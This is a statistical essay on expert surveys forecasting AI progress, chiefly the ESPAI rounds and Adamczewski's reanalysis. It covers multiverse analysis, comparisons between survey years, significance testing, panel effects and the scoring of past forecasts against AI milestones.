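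In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed running the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and showing all the results. They tried this on a study of 275 women that had reported opposite links between fertility and religiosity for single women and women in relationships. The published p-value was 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 1% of the time.

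The original researchers had made five decisions while preparing their data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile. Steegen and colleagues took most of the alternatives from papers by the same research group. The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, or 120 after Steegen and colleagues removed those with inconsistent choices. Only seven of the 120 gave a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

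Uri Simonsohn and colleagues published a related method, specification-curve analysis, in 2020. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks which choices produced each one, so readers can see which choices matter.

The ESPAI code that Adamczewski published as tadamcz has settings for most of the choices an analyst would want to vary:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question | HLMI, FAOL, or both pooled | 3 |
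| Format | fixed years, fixed probabilities, or both | 3 |
| Curve | gamma, Weibull or generalised gamma, each with three fitting rules; two flexible families | 11 |
| Combining rule | mean or median of probabilities; geometric mean of odds, with or without limits; mean of years | 5 |

That makes 3 × 3 × 11 × 5 = 495 combinations. Adamczewski rules out three of the five combining rules for a headline result, which leaves 198. Choices about cleaning and weighting would add more. Adamczewski gives a table of dates for three combinations and shows several others only as charts.

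Readers of a histogram of all 198 results could easily mistake the most frequent result for the one most likely to be correct, which Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call an "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. The choice of curve hardly affects the forecast, so the results would fall into 18 groups of 11 near-duplicates. Adding ten more families of curves would make the groups larger without adding evidence.

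They also warn against mixing analyses that answer different questions. If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, the choice between them belongs in the grid, and the gap between 2047 and 2116 reflects uncertainty about that event's date. If respondents had two events in mind, the gap is not a sign of fragility, just as it would not be if forecasts for automating truck drivers and surgeons differed, and the analyst should run a separate grid for each question.

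People who disagree about what to include can reach different conclusions from the same data. Rohrer and colleagues describe a specification-curve analysis that found only a small link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being. Critics reran it on the same data sets with the choices they preferred and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls.

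### From 2047 to 2073

The three combinations in the table differ in several ways at once, so the table alone can't show which change moved the date. A fourth combination, which pools the two questions but keeps the gamma curves and the mean, helps separate their effects. Its curve is the average of the two older curves, so their published points give a rough estimate of it.

| Question | Curve and rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
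|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | gamma, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | gamma, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled (estimate) | gamma, mean | about 2036 | 2071 to 2080 | probably after 2200 |
| Pooled | flexible, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 50% date is the year when the two older curves add up to 100%. Drawing straight lines between their published points puts this at about 2080, while allowing for the way both curves flatten over time gives about 2071. Pooling alone therefore moves the 50% date 24 to 33 years later than 2047. The other changes move it by between seven years earlier and two years later.

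Making the changes in the opposite order leads to the same conclusion. Adamczewski notes that applying the new method to HLMI and FAOL separately gives 50% dates very similar to those from the old method. The HLMI date therefore stays near 2047 until the analyst pools the two questions, and pooling accounts for nearly all of the 26-year move to 2073.

The 20% and 80% columns show a different pattern. Pooling moves the 20% date by only about five years, from 2031 to 2036, and taking the median adds another twelve. Pooling delays the 80% date by roughly a century or more. Even if the HLMI curve had reached 100%, the FAOL curve would have to be at 60% for their average to be 80%, and the FAOL curve takes more than seven centuries to rise from 50% to 80%. Taking the median then brings the date forward to 2103. The HLMI forecast's 80% date of 2110 is close to 2103 only because these two large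 changes nearly cancel.

Adamczewski's own ratings understate the effect of pooling, which moves the 50% date more than any other change. Adamczewski rates the numerical impact of the change to the median as "high" and that of the flexible curves as "minimal", but rates pooling only for its effect on understanding and communication, which is also "high". Adamczewski is least confident in the change to the median, which sets both ends of the forecast, and most confident in showing the spread of opinion, which doesn't change any of the dates.

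The 50% date in the FAOL row is 2110, but the published date is 2116. Adamczewski quotes both figures without explaining the difference. A different starting year can't be the cause, because it would have moved the HLMI date too. The two analyses may have included slightly different sets of answers, or their software may have fitted some curves differently. The 2110 could even be a copying error, since it is also the 80% date for HLMI in the row above.

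The six-year difference amounts to at most three percentage points of probability, because the FAOL curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50% and is flattening by then. FAOL dates this far away are also too uncertain for the last digit to mean much. Grace and colleagues have a similar discrepancy, giving the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table.

### Choices made after seeing the answers

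A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers file before they see their results, so that they can't choose a method because they like the result it gives. Grace and colleagues preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis. They had also averaged gamma curves since 2016, so they are very unlikely to have picked the method to get 2047.

A method fixed in advance can still be the wrong one. In *Multicurious* (2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, Short and colleagues say that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. This is true of the choice to use a gamma curve.

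It is also unclear how much of the analysis the plan covered. The paper mentions it in one sentence and doesn't mark which results followed from it. In the appendix, the team says it "observed cases" of falling probabilities and non-numerical answers and treated them as errors. That sounds as if the team settled some rules after looking at the data, although it had used nearly the same rules in 2022.

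The plan also couldn't bind anyone else. Adamczewski knew the published dates before choosing a method, as anyone reanalysing a finished survey must. The stated reasons for the four changes don't depend on the dates they produce, and the ratings make the doubt explicit. But an equally careful analyst who pooled the questions and kept the mean would have reported an 80% date about a century later or more.

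*Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends multiverse analysis for this situation, because showing every defensible result leaves less room for selective reporting. In future rounds, the ESPAI organisers could take an approach that requires less work. Since a few settings in the code define each analysis, they could publish the settings for the headline forecast before they look at the responses, then run the other combinations afterwards.

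### Which date to quote

The 2023 paper has two headline dates, but six of the seven citing articles in Adamczewski's sample that gave either one gave HLMI alone. (Of the other 13 articles, 11 gave no numbers from the survey at all.)

If HLMI and FAOL had been equally likely choices for each of those six articles, the chance of all six using HLMI would have been 1 in 64. So the preference is probably real, even in such a small sample, but the reason for it is less clear. Three of the six have titles about catastrophic or existential risk, which an earlier date makes more urgent. But more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, and the paper's abstract gives the HLMI date first, so some authors may have copied the first date they saw.

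Adamczewski's remedy is to report the pooled forecast by its 20% and 80% dates, 2048 and 2103. The shortest suggested wording is that experts think full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between those years. That is a little too strong, because the range contains only 60% of the probability.

Two dates convey uncertainty much better than one, but these two also change the most when the mean replaces the median. With the mean, the summary would describe full automation as unlikely by about 2036 and probable only after 2200. The 50% date, which Adamczewski would prefer people not quote, stays in or close to the 2070s under either rule. A short summary could include the 50% date as well and state that the other two are medians. It should also name the question, because the choice between HLMI and FAOL alone moves the 50% date by decades.

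In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts calls the new analysis "illuminating" and recommends it to anyone interested in how to collect and present experts' estimates. The later journal version of the survey paper still reports HLMI and FAOL separately.

### Are experts' timelines longer than people have been told?

In January 2025, Vasco Grilo shared the reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025), which mostly quotes Adamczewski. The title is phrased as a question, but the forum's automatic summary presented longer timelines as the finding.

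Whether the claim is true depends on what people had been told. The pooled forecast is 17 years later than the HLMI forecast at 20% and 26 years later at 50%, but seven years earlier at 80%. It is earlier than the FAOL forecast at all three points, by 3, 37 and 740 years. The title is fair for someone who had read only that experts expect human-level AI by 2047, the earlier of two published dates. But the reanalysis uses the same answers from October 2023, so anyone who knew both dates learned nothing new about how long experts expect it to take.

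The claim is stronger against other forecasts from that period. Grace and colleagues list several with 50% dates between 2039 and 2060, all earlier than 2073. But those forecasts were about artificial general intelligence or AI that transforms the economy, and either could arrive before machines can do every job.

At least a quarter of the experts seem to be 100% sure of full automation by 2103, but the survey asked nobody about that year. Half of the respondents had the fixed-probabilities form, where the highest probability was 90%, so for them any figure near 100% comes from the curve that Adamczewski drew beyond their last answer. One commenter, Dillon Grannis, pointed out the apparent certainty and doubted that these respondents were really experts. Grilo agreed that they must be overconfident, which may be true of some of them.

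Grilo also offered to bet $10,000 that a forecasting question about superintelligent AI would not resolve by the end of 2028, and suggested that people turned the bet down because they didn't really believe in short timelines. Another commenter said the reason was that people who expect superintelligence to kill them would have no use for the winnings. The bet doesn't test the reanalysis. The old HLMI forecast reaches 20% only in 2031, and the pooled one in 2048, so someone who trusted either would take Grilo's side.

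## Comparing surveys from different years

Across the ESPAI rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI went from 2061 to 2060 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the last step as a "13-year shift". But each round questioned a different sample, and the organisers changed parts of the survey between rounds. The dates therefore don't by themselves show that AI researchers held steady for six years and then changed their minds in a little over one, during which ChatGPT launched.

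Grace and colleagues report these dates:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on HLMI / FAOL | 259 / 97 | 461 / 202 | 1,714 / 774 |

(The 2016 counts include answers that the analysts later removed.)

Only the 50% date for HLMI moved earlier both times. The 10% dates for both milestones were still later in 2023 than in 2016.

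### Years ahead and calendar dates

Both question formats ask about years from the survey date, and the analysts convert the answers to calendar dates. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first round, 2042 in the second and 2043 in the third. A respondent whose beliefs stayed the same from 2016 to 2022 should therefore have given a higher probability for "within 20 years" in 2022, or said a 50% chance was six years closer. People who give round numbers may not make this adjustment. If they answer "30%" or "20 years" every time, their forecast date moves a year later each year.

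This makes the standstill between 2016 and 2022 look different, because the 50% date would have moved to 2067 if the 2022 respondents had given the same numbers as the 2016 ones. In its summary of the 2022 round, AI Impacts said the timeline had become about eight years shorter, because the wait for a 50% chance had fallen from 45 years to 37. Grace and colleagues describe the same change as one year. Both are right, since AI Impacts counted years from the survey and Grace and colleagues compared calendar dates.

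If respondents had repeated the same round number of years in 2022 and 2023, the forecast date would have moved about a year later, so this habit can't explain why it moved 13 years earlier. Rounding may explain a little of the change. AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 wait as 36.6 years and the date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later reported the date as 2060. Measured from 2059, the change is 12 years.

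### What else changed between 2022 and 2023

Chance probably does not explain the HLMI result. The 2023 curve rises from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110, flattening along the way, so it must reach at least 56% by 2060, when the 2022 curve reaches 50%. With 461 answers in one round and 1,714 in the other, sampling error would rarely produce a difference of more than about five points. The FAOL curves are flatter, so the move from 2138 to 2164 between the first two rounds may amount to only a few percentage points. Chance could easily produce that difference with the smaller FAOL samples of 97 and 202 answers.

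The most visible change was the list of venues, which grew from two to six. Grace and colleagues checked the effect by comparing the 2023 answers of authors from the two original venues, NeurIPS and ICML, with those of either everyone else or the full sample (the paper is unclear which). The NeurIPS and ICML authors were 58% of the people who opened the survey. The 50% dates differed by 0.25 years for HLMI and 6.3 years for FAOL. Under either comparison, leaving out the new venues would move the HLMI date by at most three months and the FAOL date by at most 6.3 years, compared with a total FAOL change of 48 years. For most of the narrow tasks, the difference was less than six months. The largest was 4.5 years, for beating professional testers at all Atari games.

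This check can't show whether the mix of researchers publishing at NeurIPS and ICML changed between 2022 and 2023. The trait most clearly linked to HLMI dates is the region where people earned their first degree. In 2023, people with first degrees from Asia gave 39% of the HLMI answers and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Even if none of them had taken part in 2022, adding them in 2023 would have made the date only about four years earlier (0.39 × 11).

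A year of publicity about AI could also have changed who replied. If opinions across the whole mailing list had stayed the same, the gap between respondents and non-respondents would have had to shift by about seven percentage points between the rounds to produce the six-point rise at 2060. A shift that large is possible but seems unlikely, because both invitations were vague about the topic and had similar response rates (17% and 15%).

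The switch to a larger code for "never" (100,000,000 years in 2023) cannot explain why the forecast moved earlier. If the switch had any effect, it made the 2023 forecast later.

AI Impacts also lists "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" for 2023. I find this the hardest change to dismiss, at least for FAOL, where earlier questions may influence the answer. Nobody can measure its effect afterwards, because the people who saw the old order answered in a different year. The organisers could avoid the problem in future by giving a random tenth of each new sample the previous round's questionnaire. They could then measure the effect of the redesign by comparing that tenth with the rest of the sample, and measure changes from other causes by comparing it with the previous round's respondents.

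### Yuen's test

Grace and colleagues tested the change between 2022 and 2023 on the fixed-probabilities form, where respondents type a number of years. Answers like "never" would make an ordinary comparison of means useless, so they used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. To get a trimmed mean, the analyst sorts the answers, discards a fixed share from each end (usually a fifth) and averages the rest.

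Suppose ten people answer 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 50 and 100 years and "never". If "never" is coded as 100,000,000, the mean is about 10 million years. Trimming removes the two lowest and two highest answers, and the remaining six average about 24 years. The code for "never" doesn't affect this average as long as fewer than a fifth of the answers are "never".

The test then divides the difference between the two trimmed means by its standard error:

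T = (m₁ − m₂) / √(d₁ + d₂), where d = (n − 1) × s² / [h × (h − 1)].

Here m is a group's trimmed mean, n is its number of answers and h is the number left after trimming. s² is the variance of the winsorised answers, in which the nearest remaining value replaces each discarded answer. For HLMI, the difference was 12.5 years and T was 4.96, so the standard error was about 2.5 years.

Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version of the test, which doesn't assume that T follows a textbook distribution. It shifts the two groups so that their trimmed means are equal, then redraws respondents from each group thousands of times. The p-value is the share of redraws in which chance alone produces a T as large as the real one. Every p-value in the paper's table is a multiple of 0.0002, which suggests 5,000 redraws. The p-value for HLMI is listed as zero, meaning that no redraw produced a T that large.

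The answers are in years ahead, and the two surveys were about 1.3 years apart. A group of researchers with unchanged beliefs should therefore have given waits 1.3 years shorter in 2023. The right-hand column subtracts this, to show how far the calendar dates moved:

| 50% chance of | Years shorter in 2023 (95% interval) | p-value | Change in calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 (7.6 to 17.4) | below 0.001 | 11.2 (6.3 to 16.1) |
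| FAOL | 37.5 (13.1 to 62.0) | 0.005 | 36.2 (11.8 to 60.7) |
| Automating AI researchers | 21.8 (8.6 to 35.1) | 0.007 | 20.5 (7.3 to 33.8) |
| Automating the last occupation | 31.7 (4.5 to 59.0) | 0.026 | 30.4 (3.2 to 57.7) |
| A bestselling novel | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.7) | 0.004 | 4.8 (1.1 to 8.4) |
| Automating retail salespeople | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) | 0.006 | 2.2 (−0.3 to 4.6) |

The HLMI result easily holds up after the correction. The FAOL result also holds up, but its interval is so wide that the true change could be 12 years or 60 years.

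These results cover only half of the sample. For the other half, Grace and colleagues point out that the 2023 wait on the fixed-years form was 34 years, shorter than the 37 years for both formats together in 2022. The fixed-years form also gave later forecasts than the other form in 2022, so that group's wait that year must have been more than 37 years. It fell by at least three years, or about two after allowing for the time between the surveys. This is much weaker evidence than Yuen's test, but it supports the same conclusion.

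### Thirty-nine tests at once

Grace and colleagues ran the same test on 39 milestones: HLMI, FAOL, five questions about occupations and 32 narrow tasks. At a threshold of 0.05, 13 of the 39 showed a significant change, and in all 13 the 2023 respondents gave earlier dates. About two would have looked significant by chance if nobody had changed their mind.

The Bonferroni correction for running many tests divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Only HLMI passes at 0.05 / 39, or 0.0013. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It aims to keep false positives to 5% of the results declared significant, and it retains six of the 13: HLMI, FAOL, AI researchers, retail salespeople, the bestselling novel and translating speech in a new language. An analyst who regards HLMI and FAOL as the two questions that matter could use a threshold of 0.025, which both pass.

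Accounting for elapsed time removes more of the 13 than the Benjamini–Hochberg method does. Only the first five rows of the table have an interval entirely above 1.3 years. For the other eight, including retail salespeople, respondents may have kept the same calendar date in mind and been a year closer to it. Three of the five are also closely related, because people who got the FAOL question had just answered the questions about AI researchers and the last occupation. If those people were unusually optimistic in 2023, all three results would move together.

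Grace and colleagues found a modest change in the narrow-task forecasts when they used the combined forecasts from both formats. The 50% date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year. They report a standard deviation of 2.0 years and a standard error of 0.18, but dividing 2.0 by √32 gives a standard error of 0.35. The average change is still nearly three of these larger standard errors from zero.

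### Later than in 2016

The forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, but the dates for most of the concrete steps towards it moved later. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues trace back to 2016, 15 had later dates in the recent surveys and three had earlier ones. The dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople were also later than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

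Part of this contradiction arises because the expected wait for a task can get shorter while the forecast date gets later. If respondents thought a task was five years away in 2016 and three years away in 2023, the date moved from 2021 to 2026. The survey form also can't produce a date in the past, so any task with a 2016 forecast earlier than 2023 had to move later. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in the survey, including any they thought AI could already do. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks whose 2016 forecasts fell after 2023.

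The 2019 survey complicates matters further. Zhang and colleagues found that several task forecasts had moved earlier since 2016. For a bestselling novel, the 50% date went from 2059 to 2034. Their HLMI date barely changed, from 2058 to 2060. (The 2016 figure is 2058 here and not 2061 because they reanalysed the old answers with their own method of combining forecasts.)

AI Impacts cautions that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with the ESPAI, because Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions. They asked their new respondents when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a lower bar than doing every task, so people with unchanged beliefs should have given an earlier date. The new respondents gave a slightly later one, so opinion may have moved later by more than two years, with the easier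 definition hiding some of the shift.

### Asking the same people again

Surveying a new sample each time shows how a field's answers change, but the field's membership also changes as students join and others leave. Surveying the same people again, as a panel does, can show whether individuals changed their minds.

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 panel is the clearest example for HLMI. The 49 people with matched answers saw the same definition and format as in 2016. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the wait grew from 46 years to 57. The change was not statistically significant, as expected with so few people, but it runs counter to the claim that forecasts of AI's arrival keep getting earlier. It is also consistent with the suspicion that the fresh 2019 sample had become more cautious too.

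When people drop out of a panel, a careless comparison can make their departure look like a change of opinion. The full 2016 sample's date was 2058 and the panel's was 2076. Of that 18-year difference, 14 years come from people revising their answers and four from who stayed in the panel.

The same thing can happen when nobody revises anything. Suppose 100 forecasters give an event an average chance of 40%, and 30 of them, who averaged 20%, then leave. The remaining 70 average

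(100 × 40% − 30 × 20%) / 70 = 48.6%,

so the panel's forecast jumps by nearly nine points although every member thinks exactly what they thought before. New members can have the same effect. The remedy is to compute each change only from people who answered both times, and to report separately how the people who left or joined differed.

Even a panel result describes only the people who answered both surveys. The 49 people in Zhang and colleagues' panel were also three years older and more senior by 2019, and the panel could not include anyone who had entered the field since 2016.

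AI Impacts planned a larger panel in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had seen before instead of a new random selection. Its August 2022 summary has no separate results for this group. Those results would be valuable because some of these people could have made forecasts in 2016, 2019 and 2022, all in response to questions whose wording is known.

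LEAP is designed as a panel. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025, and it reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Few people may have left the panel in those nine months. The drawback of a panel is that its questions must stay the same, even when someone finds a fault in the wording, as happened with LEAP's scenario question.

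### Surveys since 2023

The ESPAI's organisers appear to have newer results. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought". The number of researchers doesn't match the 2016, 2022 or 2023 round, so the results probably come from a later survey.

"Sooner" shows a change of opinion since 2023 only if it means an earlier calendar date, because the wait gets shorter as time passes even when the forecast date stays the same. The comparison should also use HLMI forecasts from both surveys, compare answers only within the same question format, and combine forecasts by the same rule. If the share of respondents with usable HLMI answers were the same as in 2023, about 975 of the 1,580 respondents would have given one. Sampling error would then rarely produce a gap of more than four percentage points between the two curves in any year.

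In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of 675 respondents preferred slower progress, but the two figures can't show how much support for a slowdown has changed, because the questions differed. The 2023 respondents chose which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and the slowest option was "much slower". A researcher could favour a halt at the most advanced companies and still feel most optimistic about AI as a whole progressing at its current speed. Neither question was about when HLMI will arrive, so the answers can't extend the series of HLMI dates.

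LEAP's 2026 forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence isn't directly comparable with the ESPAI's forecast of 2047, made two and a half years earlier. LEAP's experts are a chosen panel, the milestone is defined differently, and the 2050 date assumes that it is reached before 2100. The median expert considered that assumption 80% likely to hold. Without it, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the 50% date moves to the late 2050s, a decade later than the ESPAI's. Because the panels and definitions still differ, neither the original gap nor the adjusted one shows whether experts changed their minds.

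## Checking the forecasts against events

Comparing survey rounds shows how forecasts changed, but not whether they became more accurate. HLMI and FAOL haven't been achieved, so analysts instead check the surveys' forecasts of nearer-term milestones, such as winning a maths competition or folding laundry.

### Scoring a curve at a date

To score a forecast curve, an analyst picks a date, reads off the probability p that the curve gives for it, and checks whether the milestone had happened by then. The Brier score is the squared miss:

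Brier score = (p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the milestone had happened and 0 if it hadn't. Lower is better. A 30% forecast for something that happened scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it hadn't happened, the same forecast would score 0.09. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

The log score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two scores treat confident mistakes very differently:

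| Forecast for a milestone that happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 0% | 1.00 | infinite |

If FAOL arrives by 2073, everyone on the fixed-years form who typed 0% for that date will have an infinite log score, and the group's average score will be infinite too. The Brier score is more practical for a survey with so many zeros.

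Both scores reward honesty. Someone who believes q but says p can expect a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q.

A score at a single date can hide a large error in timing. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. AI solved one in September 2026, so the forecast scores 0.16, which seems good even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Adding up the scores for every year would properly penalise forecasts that put the event too late, but it requires a probability for each year.

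Checking whether forecasters are calibrated takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but poor calibration is sometimes visible before the outcomes are known. In late 2024 the researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI. For a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, Carlini (2025) found that the intervals overlapped so little that at most half could contain the result.

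### The 2016 forecasts in 2023

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 ESPAI's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, using the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions. In the survey, a task counts as feasible if a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any lab tries. Outsiders can't observe what labs could do, so Levermore counted a task as feasible at a given date if a lab had publicly done it within the following year. What AI had done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, therefore tests the forecasts of what would be feasible five and a half years after the survey.

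Levermore judged that ten tasks had been feasible. Sorting the published list by forecast gives:

| Median forecast for the scoring date | Tasks | Judged feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The average Brier score was 0.21, and Levermore concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job". They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures) if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times closer.

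To get these scores, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability reached. A task with a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10% until the tenth year. Levermore thought this unfair to the experts, but it makes little difference, because drawing straight lines between the points they entered also raises the probabilities of tasks that didn't happen. With straight lines, the average score is 0.22. It is 0.23 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones, so the evidence against a modest lean in either direction is weak.

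"Fairly good" is also generous. Levermore estimated that the forecasts implied about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible. Giving every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The respondents were right about how many tasks AI would manage, but their views on which ones barely improved the score. Levermore saw more skill in those views because randomly reassigning the forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. However, that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

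The score depends heavily on the verdicts about which tasks were feasible. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of feasible tasks ran from 7 to 15. If five more had been feasible, all from the group rated 10%, the score would have been 0.34, slightly worse than picking probabilities at random. Soon after publication, Levermore changed the verdict on two tasks, which changed the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

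One disputed task was writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades. In the comments on the forum version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an essay by GPT-3.5 was rated "a 5 - maybe a 6", which the commenter considered not quite a high mark. Levermore thought GPT-4 would pass and that OpenAI had probably finished it by February 2023. But OpenAI hadn't released it yet, so under Levermore's rule the task still counted as not achieved.

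The 2016 forecasts are now due for a second scoring. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away, in mid-2026. Linear interpolation between the medians implies that about 18 tasks should have been feasible by then. The fixed-years form also included a ten-year horizon, so analysts can now test which question format was more accurate. For a song good enough for the US top 40, one group's median was 50% within ten years and the other's was 27.5%. The Brier scores for these forecasts, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.53 if the task was feasible by mid-2026, and 0.25 and 0.08 if it wasn't.

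### Tasks that AI could already do

Critics were harsher about the 2022 round. Respondents that summer still put several tasks about five years away, including some that ChatGPT could do when it launched in November and at least one that AI had clearly done before the survey opened. Other forecasts had moved in the right direction, such as the median time until AI could answer open-ended factual questions, which fell from ten years in the 2016 survey to about three.

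The questionnaire may explain a little of this. On the fixed-years form, someone who thinks a task is already feasible can only type 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years, and the curve an analyst fits to those answers might reach 50% in year one or year eight. But people with the fixed-probabilities form could have answered zero years, and their medians were still above zero. Many respondents probably hadn't kept up with progress outside their own area. Carlini suspected the same of some readers, who thought AI would still lose to half the entrants in a programming contest by 2027, although an existing model could probably already beat that half.

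If a respondent's knowledge of AI is two years out of date, all of their dates may be about two years too late. This is a different mistake from misjudging the pace of progress. A two-year error is serious in a forecast for a task expected in three years, but it matters little for a forecast of HLMI in 2047.

### Five milestones from 2023

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Five tasks have fairly clear definitions and cover different kinds of work. The 2016 dates come from Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which converts the medians to calendar years.

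| Task | Main conditions | 50% date, 2016 | 50% date, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-unsolved maths problem | chosen from a list, "without more input from humans" | not asked | 2050 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | routinely, and must also come up with the theorems | 2066 | 2045 |
| Win the Putnam, a maths contest for undergraduates | as well as the best human entrants | 2051 | by 2033 |
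| Find and fix a security flaw | in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use, from a one-sentence instruction | not asked | by 2033 |
| Fold laundry | as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2021 or 2022 | by 2033 |

The forecast for the unsolved problem was far too late. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. More than 1,000 researchers had answered a further ESPAI round in December 2024, and their median date for this milestone was even later, about 2054.

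Judging whether the milestone has been met requires knowing how much mathematicians steered the work. Under the survey's definition, people may supply the list of problems but can't help after that. However, the milestone requires only that a leading lab could do it within a year. Since hundreds of problems have been solved, it seems very likely that a lab could get at least one solution without human help.

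Whether AI can produce publishable theorems is harder to judge, because the system must also choose what to prove. Solving open problems doesn't directly show that ability, since mathematicians had already posed the questions. Respondents expected AI to produce publishable theorems five years before it solved the unsolved problem, but the extra condition could easily reverse the order in which AI achieves the two tasks.

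AI can almost certainly match the best Putnam entrants by now, about 25 years before the 2051 date forecast in the 2016 survey. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. By September 2026 it had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a computer can check.

The security flaw milestone requires a system to both find the flaw and fix it. Todd cites the research group METR, which found that by April 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability. Many patches take less time than that, so this milestone too has probably been met, although METR's test tasks are only indirect evidence. An accepted patch from an unguided system would be stronger evidence.

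AI's success in mathematics is very weak evidence that it can fold laundry. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within five and a half years, and Levermore judged that AI had missed that date. A video of a robot neatly folding a shirt would show quality but not speed, so a judge would need to time the robot against a shop employee on a mixed pile of clothes. The 2023 forecast can't be shown to be too early until 2033.

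### Researchers, superforecasters and company leaders

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts came closer. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd thinks you would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders predicted in six months would take six to 18 months.

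The comparison relies mainly on forecasts for the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours long by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
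| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks. But the forecasters, including the groups that expected slower progress, were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Todd compares central forecasts with results and doesn't calculate Brier or log scores, so the ranking doesn't reflect how confident each group was. The comparison covers a handful of measures, several of which depend on the same models. It also includes Todd's own forecasts, and the company leaders weren't answering the same set of questions.

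Another set of forecasters also tended to underestimate progress over one year, but much less than the LEAP panel. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

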